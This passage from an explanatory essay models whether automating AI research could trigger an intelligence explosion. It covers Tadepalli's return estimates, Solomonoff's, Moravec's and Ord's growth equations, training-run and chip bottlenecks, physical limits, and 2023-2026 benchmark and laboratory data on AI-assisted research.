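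That central value depends on how Tadepalli weighted four very different estimates of efficiency growth. He gave half the weight to the estimate of how fast the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score is falling, because that compute determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can have. He divided the other half equally among estimates for language-model training, image recognition, and gains that work equally at every scale. This last estimate is only 9% a year. Without it, the efficiency returns would be 1.26 instead of 1.07. If growth in experimental compute counted as part of the growth in research input, they would instead be 0.80.

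The capability returns take more steps to estimate, because no one has a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used task length instead. He assumed that AI can do all tasks shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and that the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With k = 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

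He then removed the part of the time horizon's growth that came from larger training runs, since compute is fixed in his model. The remaining growth shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 3.2 a year. After dividing by the growth in research staff and by 1 − σ, he got capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the ceiling about elevenfold.

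This condition is less secure than it looks, because the estimate of k comes from the 15 tasks in METR's test suite that took skilled people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. METR chose the tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match the mix of work in an AI laboratory. They also provide little evidence about projects that take months, which AI would have to take over late in an explosion. Tadepalli compared the result with two other sets of tasks and found values of 1.87 for software developers and 1.34 for a wide range of occupations, but neither set samples AI research. Even so, more than one estimate would have to be wrong for the condition to fail. The capability returns would be about 1.4 if only k changed, to 0.52, and about 1.3 if only σ changed, to 0. If both changed, the returns would fall below 1, to about 0.5.

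### What 49% means

To allow for all this uncertainty at once, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The median capability returns in these draws are 2.01, well below the central value of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up. The median of the lower of the two returns is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold.

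Tadepalli's 49% is the share of draws that led to an explosion, using ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and says the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. Different ranges would give a different share, as with the 60% that Davidson and Houlden got from their range for r.

Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, a more robust result because it doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

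The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments or training. It therefore can't show whether a lack of compute for experiments would stop an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this question. If research needs near-frontier experiments in fixed proportion to labour, an explosion could fail even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. The 49% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as a guide to software-only explosions, although one omission works in the other direction. An AI with far better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue might need fewer experiments for each discovery, but the model would count it only as more efficient at choosing ideas.

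The time periods don't match well either. The staff figures mostly cover the years since late 2022, while the main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025. If efficiency responds to research with a delay, the ratio compares effort with the wrong results.

### Feedback through the rest of the economy

So far we have assumed a fixed number of chips, which is reasonable for an explosion lasting a few months. But over several years, AI could also help design better chips, and its earnings could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, each of which can make research in the others more productive.

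Two feedback loops counteract the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the technological loop, better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, some of those researchers improve chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which gives companies and governments more money to spend on research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would be enough alone.

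A small example, separate from the paper's calibration, shows why other sectors matter. Suppose AI does all software research, and the returns to software research are 0.8, so progress would slow if chips never improved. Suppose AI labour also contributes 5% of research effort on chips. The historical record of chip density implies a λ/β of about 5, so AI's contribution to chip research has returns of 0.05 × 5, or 0.25. Better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers, so the two returns add. The total is 1.05, just above the threshold of 1.

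In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes that AI automates all software research and a modest 5% of research in other sectors. Full automation of software research is a strong assumption, and the simulation doesn't predict when it will happen.

Some tasks in every sector of this wider economy may still need people, and these bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues find that they don't if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's capability condition similarly requires the share of work that only people can do to keep shrinking quickly.

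If chips can improve, the objection that compute is fixed is also weaker, because a laboratory with more computers can run more experiments, whatever σ is. But the explosion then depends on physical production. Someone has to build the factories, make the chips and supply the electricity before a better design adds any computing power, and a sceptic of the six-year result can reasonably ask how long that takes.

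## How fast the loop can turn, and what stops it

The oldest mathematical models of an intelligence explosion depend on how short the wait for more computing power can become. If AI designers run on the computers they improve, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years in total.

Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits this example to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. But Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used different equations, in which the AI designers become more numerous instead of faster. Let c be the size of the research community, people and AI together, with human computer scientists alone counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and s the yearly spending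 on AI researchers. Then

**rate of growth of c = s × x**

**proportional growth rate of x = 0.173 × c**

With the figure of 0.173, computing power per dollar doubles every four years while c is 1, which was roughly the pace in 1985. Once there are as many AI researchers as human ones, c is 2 and the doubling time is two years. Cheaper computing then makes it possible to run more AI researchers, whose work lowers the price of computing further.

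With any positive level of spending, both quantities reach infinity in a finite time. If s is 1, a year's budget buys AI capacity equal to the whole human community at starting prices, and Solomonoff calculated that the quantities reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.5 years.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case. But his equations reach that growth only about six weeks before the infinity, when the cost of computing would be halving every 15 days. Designing, building and installing a new generation of chips in 15 days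 seems implausible, so even the hundredfold gain is doubtful on that schedule.

### How little speed-up is enough

Moravec wanted to know how weak the feedback could be and still give an infinite result. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the growth exponent as 1 + 1/n and found the solution

**A = (n / (n − t))^n**

which becomes infinite when t reaches n. No exponent above 1 is small enough to avoid this, but a small one postpones it for a long time. If capability starts out doubling every two years, an exponent of 1.5 takes it to infinity in about six years. An exponent of 1.01 takes nearly 290.

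Moravec's earlier equations imply that such a process could be hard to recognise, because a forecaster with ordinary data would see a plain exponential for most of it. In the optimistic version, each piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed. Moravec assumed that people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually add to their work. If speed doubles every two years at first, it is less than 1% above the old trend 14 years before it becomes infinite, 55% above the trend three years before, and about ten times the trend three and a half months before.

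The programmer Hal Finney objected on a mailing list in 1999 that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. Jones's equation represents diminishing returns with β and coordination losses with λ, and these effects can reduce the growth exponent to 1 or below.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

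In the equation k × A^p, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord points out that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Consider instead

**rate of growth of A = k × A × log A**

The proportional growth rate is k × log A. It rises as A rises, so the doubling time keeps shrinking and growth is super-exponential. But each tenfold gain in A adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate, which is too little to reach infinity at a finite date. The solution is

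**A = A₀^(e^(kt))**

which means that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. The first doubling takes four and a half months, and by the end of the third year a doubling takes under three weeks. After ten years A would have more than a thousand digits and would still be finite.

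Moravec had found much the same equation in 2003 and noticed that a small change to it alters the outcome. If the logarithm is squared, the solution again reaches infinity in a finite time, which in the example above would be seven and a half months.

Ord suggests how a law like A log A might arise, where A is the number of AI researchers. Each researcher's contribution might rise with the logarithm of the total number, because they learn a little from each other's results. But he thinks the range of such laws is narrow, because slight duplication of effort, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could push growth below exponential. If research were continuous, this kind of growth would have little practical importance.

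### Infinitely many turns in a finite time

Research advances in steps, because a new model can't help anyone until its developers have finished training it. A differential equation treats every small gain as if it immediately helped to produce the next, so Ord instead counts separate turns of the loop. The generation time is how long one turn takes.

This changes the results a great deal. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the gain of A² is instead added once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. That is very fast, but A is still finite after any finite number of years.

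Singular growth is still possible if the turns get shorter. Write Tₙ for the time the nth turn takes and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. Ord proves that

**A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite**

For capability to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many turns have to fit into that time, and their gains have to add up without limit. He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. Larger gains can't make up for turns that don't shorten fast enough. If each turn doubles capability and takes a year, capability rises 1,024-fold in ten years but stays finite. If the first turn takes a year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, capability becomes infinite after two years, even if each turn only adds 1.

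The table shows how quickly the generation time has to fall, with a first turn of one year.

| Time taken by turn n | First 10 turns | First 1,000 turns | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | no limit |
| 1/n years | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | no limit |
| 1/n² years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| half the turn before | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2 years |

This is also the best way to state Moravec's finding. Suppose every generation of machines takes the same amount of thought to design, and the first turn takes a year. If the nth generation runs n times as fast as the first, the nth turn takes 1/n years and the total time grows without limit. If it runs n² times as fast, the total is finite. Doubling in speed each generation also meets this Zeno condition, but it is much faster than necessary. By the twentieth generation it makes machines about half a million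 times as fast as the first, compared with 400 times under n². The border between finite and unlimited totals lies lower still, at speeds that grow only slightly faster than n.

The theorem classifies processes by their behavior in the limit, which can be a poor guide to their early growth. Ord compares two extreme loops. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four turns, or just over two years, yet the growth is not singular because A never becomes infinite in finite time. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, but A gains only about 2 in the same two years and takes about a century to become infinite. For someone worried about the next decade, the first loop is therefore the greater concern.

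### Training runs, experiments and chips

Real generation times could shrink by different amounts depending on which part of AI is improving. Ord puts generation times at seconds for a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), months for a better pretraining method, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the patterns on advanced chips.

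Speed does not limit the scaffold loop. An AI system could already rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but the model inside would stay the same. Ord expects the improvements to run out quickly, in which case the total gain would be finite.

Training runs are the main obstacle to an intelligence explosion driven by software. Suppose each generation of AI takes nine months to develop, six for research and three for training. AI researchers that think 30 times as fast might cut the research to six days, if they never had to wait for experiments. The generation would still take over three months, because training would take as long as before.

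Developers can shorten a training run by accepting a smaller improvement in the model. If better methods make training 100 times as efficient, the same chips could reproduce the old model in less than a day, or train a far better one over the full three months. A laboratory that split the gain evenly between the two would train for nine days with ten times the effective compute. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without preventing it, assuming runs keep getting shorter.

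The delay could still be large. In the note's spreadsheet model, an explosion that starts with 100-day training runs takes about three times as long as one with no retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. The corresponding figures for 30-day runs are about twice as long and more than seven months. Forethought calls the note rough and has limited confidence in these figures, but they suggest that forecasts of an explosion lasting a few weeks have left out retraining time.

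Researchers can shorten experiments more than full training runs, because they can do many experiments on small models. A laboratory can also finish an experiment sooner by giving it more chips, though this leaves fewer chips for other experiments. Neither method helps when an improvement's value appears only at full scale, because the time needed to test it then depends on the length of the largest runs.

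Feedback through hardware is slower than feedback through software. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design or chip production. Better design work speeds up only part of the two hardware loops. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if engineers at the chipmaker Intel received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that the engineers could learn nothing from them. He didn't expect chips to start improving ten times as fast. Human engineers do much of their work at the speed of their own brains. That speed limit changes in Solomonoff's scenario, but even AI engineers would have to wait for a factory.

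Manufacturing time limits how fast the loop can turn. Suppose a generation of chips takes two years, with 18 months of design work that speeds up with the chips and six months of manufacturing that doesn't. If each generation doubles computing speed, successive generations take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months. After nearly five years, chips are 16 times as fast as at the start. In Ord's version of Solomonoff's example, their speed would have become infinite after four years. Later doublings take between six and eight months, approaching a steady exponential about four times as fast as the original one. The split between design and manufacturing time is only illustrative, and building a new factory would add years.

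Ord thinks governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from automatically checked answers. That seems sensible, since generation times affect the outcome as much as the returns to research do and are far easier to measure.

### What a floor on the generation time does

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, whether a month or a minute, singular growth is impossible. Ord considers such a minimum very likely, because every kind of improvement seems to need some time that can't be eliminated.

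However, a floor on turn length may not make the growth much less dramatic. Suppose a loop doubles capability each turn, with a first turn of 12 months and each later turn 10% shorter than the one before. Without a floor, capability becomes infinite after ten years. With a floor of one month, the turns stop shrinking after the 24th, just over nine years in, when capability has risen 17 million-fold. Capability then doubles every month, and by the ten-year mark it has risen about nine billion-fold from its starting level.

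Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to begin with exponential progress at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and growth would be super-exponential. Once generation times could fall no further, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as room for improvement ran out. This assumes that each turn of the loop brings the same percentage gain. If each turn brought the same absolute gain instead, growth would become linear once generation times stopped falling.

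So rising growth rates are not a sign that growth is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity in a finite time. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, which is alarming but not singular. No one can confirm or rule out singular growth from a stretch of data alone, because it depends on how the returns and the generation times behave afterwards. A measured growth exponent above 1 (equivalent to r above 1 when AI does all the research) is evidence of acceleration only over the measured range.

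### Felten's case and two replies

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten rejected a literal singularity in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), saying he knew of no theoretical reason to expect one. He wrote that almost nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially over time, and that even super-exponential growth needn't reach infinity.

Ord's theorem supports the last point, but the claim about history is weaker. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that world population had grown by 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever. He thought the important question was whether technology allowed growth of 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity even if nothing became infinite.

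*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes an argument by some growth economists that only exponential growth is plausible. An exponent above 1 would make knowledge infinite at some future date, and an exponent below 1 would mean that knowledge started from nothing at some past date. They considered both absurd, which left only an exponent of exactly 1, meaning exponential growth.

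Sandberg replied that nobody has to assume a model holds for all time. An equation that gives infinity in 2060 might describe the years to 2050 accurately and then fail. This reply is convincing, and it is an equally good argument against treating the infinity as a forecast. Felten's argument therefore rules out the infinite end of the curve but leaves open how high the finite part goes. Felten also argued from chess that skill at designing machines may rise only with the logarithm of intelligence. That would be a stronger objection to an explosion, but nobody has shown that machine design is like chess.

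### Physical limits

Physics sets some of the limits on growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After a thousand years of expansion in all directions, the next doubling of that volume would take another 260 years, and later doublings would take longer. As Sandberg notes, any growth that needs material resources must eventually become slower than exponential.

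The Bekenstein bound also limits how much information fits into a given space with a given energy. Sandberg gives it as about 10⁴³ bits for a one-kilogram system one metre in size. A kilogram of storage drives that held 100 terabytes would hold about 10²⁸ times less than the bound allows, and if capacity doubled every two years, it would take more than 180 years to reach the bound. Engineers will meet other obstacles long before that.

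Energy sets a nearer limit. By Landauer's principle, a computer at room temperature must use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit. A computer supplied with one gigawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, combine this with limits on power, memory and communication to bound how fast an AI system can improve. They also propose capping a facility's power supply to rule out runaway growth.

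The proposal depends on how tightly energy limits research. Energy limits how many operations a computer can perform, but better algorithms can get more research out of each operation. A power cap would rule out an explosion that needs ever more computation, but software could still improve until the algorithms were nearly as good as possible. Nobody knows how far current algorithms are from that point.

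### Whether speed adds intelligence

A loop could keep speeding up without making anything more intelligent. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter raised this problem in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If the members of a simulated society and their surroundings all started to run a thousand times as fast, the inhabitants would notice no difference and would be no more intelligent, but outside observers would see a thousand years of work every year.

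Under Ord's theorem, faster computers help meet the Zeno condition but don't ensure that the gains in intelligence add up to a large increase. If each generation is twice as fast as the last but the gains start small and keep halving, infinitely many generations could pass in a finite time and leave a system only slightly more intelligent than the first. Extra computation improves programs that can use it, for instance by searching further ahead, but other programs stop improving however long they run.

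Hutter's distinction matters more for the final results of research than for its speed. A thousand years of ordinary scientific work done in one year would transform technology even if no individual scientist improved. But it would not help with problems those scientists could never solve, or with problems that need observations from an outside world still running at its usual pace.

Training data could be a similar limit. Ord suggests that a very intelligent system might still lack skills because nobody has recorded the information it would need to learn them. Today's methods need many examples, and collecting millions of records of people doing every kind of job could take years. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought considers this and similar objections and doubts that any of them would stop the acceleration.

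### How far below the ceiling growth slows

Growth towards a ceiling usually follows an S-curve, and the standard equation for one is

**rate of growth of A = k × A × (1 − A/K)**

where K is the ceiling. Sandberg uses it for a world with a finite number of useful facts, in which each new fact is harder to find than the last. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At 1% of the ceiling the proportional growth rate has fallen by only 1%. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, capability can rise 10,000-fold before the slowdown is even that large.

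Accelerating growth can also come close to a ceiling before it slows. Ord suggests subtracting a damping term that starts tiny and eventually cancels the growth. With a growth exponent of 1.5 and a damping term proportional to the square of the undamped growth rate, the doubling time keeps shrinking until A reaches about 40% of the ceiling. If the ceiling is a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings, progress accelerates for more than 18 of them.

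But this result depends on the damping staying small for that long. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns to software research fall a little with every doubling, so the damping begins at once. They put the ceiling on efficiency at 10^6 to 10^16 times the level of the software that first automates AI research, which equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. If r starts at their median of 1.2, acceleration ends after efficiency has risen 10-fold to 460-fold. If r starts at 2, it ends after a rise of 1,000-fold to 100-million-fold. With a ceiling one million times the starting level, acceleration could last about three doublings or more than eighteen, depending on the starting value of r and how early the easy improvements start to run out.

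## What the measurements of 2023 to 2026 show

AI systems now write most of the new code at some of the companies that build them. If that work has begun to accelerate AI progress, measurements of what AI can do should show the acceleration. But whether progress appears to accelerate depends partly on the unit of measurement. The progress of chess programs, for example, is linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

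### One record on two scales

The two best-known series are the ECI and METR's time horizon, here at a 50% success rate.

| Model | Date | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
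| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. Using data up to September 2026, it estimates that the score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On this scale, recent progress has been close to linear.

Progress on METR's time-horizon scale is exponential. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its own models, gives a doubling time of roughly four months, down from seven on the earlier trend. At that rate, the time horizon grows about eightfold in a year. If the ECI rises by 15 points in the same year, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about five points. The ECI therefore behaves much like the logarithm of the time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

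Both series are rough. Epoch AI finds nearly the same ECI trend in data up to December 2025 as in data up to September 2026. The four scores in the table appear to show a clear acceleration, from 9 points a year to 12 and then 16, but Epoch AI fits its trend to many more models. The size of a point also depends on the statistical model that combines the benchmarks, so a rise from 125 to 130 may not be as large an improvement as one from 160 to 165.

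METR's figures have changed with its methods. Anthropic puts the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, at about an hour and a half, but METR's table of January 2026 lists it as 60 minutes. That table implied that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is about 17-fold growth a year, compared with 8-fold for a doubling time of four months. In March, METR corrected an error and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

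METR says that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, because few of them take people that long. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR can't tell whether it would start to fail at tasks that take 20 hours or 200. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and an acceleration after the spring of 2026 might not show up in these measurements.

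### What would count as an acceleration

An acceleration would bend the ECI line upward and shorten the doubling time of METR's time horizon. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest possible signal. If the ECI began to rise by 30 points a year and five points still corresponded to one doubling, the time horizon would double every two months.

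But the time horizon can accelerate even when the failure rate falls at a steady pace. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of failing in every hour of work. If that chance is 10%, its time horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of completing, is about 7 hours. At 5% the time horizon is 14 hours, and at 1% it is 69 hours. If the failure rate falls from 10% by one percentage point a month, the time horizon takes five months to double and then two and a half months to double again. After ten months the failure rate is zero and the time horizon is infinite.

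Ord argues that an infinite average time between mistakes would mean only that a system had become perfectly reliable at the kind of task being measured. It could still be poor at learning from a few examples or at creative work, and another system might solve harder problems with much less compute. A shrinking doubling time for METR's measure is therefore only modest evidence of an intelligence explosion.

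Both series sped up in 2024, but they aren't independent evidence of an acceleration, since both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can check. AI-assisted research can't explain much of the speedup. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer produced stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, and the company didn't launch its coding agent, Claude Code, until February 2025. If AI has started to accelerate its own development, progress should have sped up again after 2024, by more than growth in compute and staff can explain.

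### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test for acceleration that can be applied before the acceleration is visible. They model AI progress as a network of causes and assign each link an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of several loops add up. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates on its own.

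In their basic model, two loops lead from algorithmic efficiency back to itself. One is the effect of past discoveries on later ones in Jones's equation. The other, which they call the core loop, runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, from there to more research, and from more research to better algorithms. After some rearrangement, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

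**efficiency gained per unit of research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1**

Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. They take the third from the relationship between ECI scores and training compute, in which 1% more effective compute adds about 0.065 points. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore adds only about 0.065 ECI points, and those must lead to at least 1% more research. This means each full point must raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 0.065, or about 15%.

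For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Almost no direct evidence supports the middle number. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

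At 9%, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to only about 0.56% more research, so the loop has a strength of 0.56. With compute and human labour fixed, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the one before.

The result of this test doesn't depend on the choice of units. If Epoch AI made its points half as large, a 1% gain in efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would bring half as much extra research, so the product would stay the same.

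A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. Suppose outside inputs, such as staff and chips, produce one unit of progress. A loop with strength s adds s more, which adds s² more, and so on. The sum of the series gives

**pace with feedback = pace without feedback ÷ (1 − s)**

A loop with a strength of 0.2 eventually raises the pace of progress by 25%. A strength of 0.56 raises it to 2.3 times the original pace, and at a strength of 1 the pace grows without limit. If Anthropic's loop had been working at 0.56 for long enough, and other companies' loops were as strong, the ECI should have started rising noticeably faster. It hasn't, so either the actual strength is lower, the effect needs more time, or something else has slowed down.

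### How much the calibration can bear

The estimate of 9% is probably too high. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than its employees reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The calculation also combines employees' opinions of Mythos Preview with the ECI score of another model.

The survey covered people's own output, but research also needs compute. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as spending on salaries suggests, a fourfold increase in labour raises research only about 1.6-fold. That is 3% per ECI point, which lowers the strength of the loop to about 0.2.

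The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, which are both disputed. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate of efficiency growth, but the highest estimate is tenfold. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows how the threshold changes with these rates, using fivefold growth in research effort as an example.

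| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 15% |
| 10× | 3× | 7% |
| 3× | 5× | 23% |
| 10× | 5× | 11% |

In the second row, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the corrected gain of 3% is too small in every row. So the conclusion that the loop is too weak holds if compute limits research as much as the salary figures imply, but it may not hold otherwise.

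The 9% gain per point is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain has been increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average would be the same if the first 8 of the 16 points had brought no gain and the last 8 had brought all of it, but each recent point would then be worth 19%, which is above their threshold. The growth in AI coding at OpenAI also suggests that the company finds each improvement more useful than the last, although the growth could partly reflect cheaper computing.

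The calibration covers only the core loop. The full test adds the economic loop, in which AI's earnings pay for more chips and data. Estimating the economic loop's strength would require five more elasticities, for which there is little evidence. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This suggests that the loop is weak through the economy as a whole, though it is probably stronger through AI companies' own revenue. If the core loop had a strength of 0.56, the economic loop would need to add only 0.44 to bring the total to 1, though it would work more slowly.

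In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper with others, call its calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, which is also the one AI companies are best placed to measure.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detail. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality.

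Claude is strongest at work with a clear goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can train a large model 52 times as fast.

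In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

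Judgement has improved more slowly. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had made a questionable choice and asked models to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the answers. It rated the model's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time, so the higher figures come from comparing AI with people's questionable choices.

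Later reports describe larger parts of the research process. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, compared with about 1% earlier in the year. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and direct the work. They also had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

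Outsiders cannot combine these reports into one measure. RAND, a research organisation, found no systematic reporting by the companies on how much of their research AI does, how much compute AI-directed experiments use, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that no system the companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

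### More automation at the same pace

These figures measure the share of the work that AI does, which can rise without speeding up progress, partly because the work left to people limits the overall speed. Suppose the 26% of research that Claude leads took no human time, and people divided their time among the other 74%. If a project needs every part of the work in fixed proportion, research would be at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Under Tadepalli's less strict assumption about how easily one task can replace another, the limit would be about 2.2. Either limit could be too low, because AI also helps people with the work they still lead.

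Anthropic has already met such a limit. When its engineers began to produce more code, reviewing it became a bottleneck, and staff now have more promising ideas than they can pursue. The company has also started using Claude to review code, and estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The reviewers' task then becomes deciding when to trust the automated review.

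AI may also do work that wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for four years. Counting all the time a person would have needed for such work as time saved therefore exaggerates AI's contribution.

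Another reason is that, by the central estimates of Cunningham and colleagues, research effort already has to triple every year to keep the pace steady. If growth in staff and experimental compute slowed to a doubling each year, AI would have to multiply research effort by another 1.5 each year to make up the difference. AI's share of the work would then rise every year while the ECI remained a straight line.

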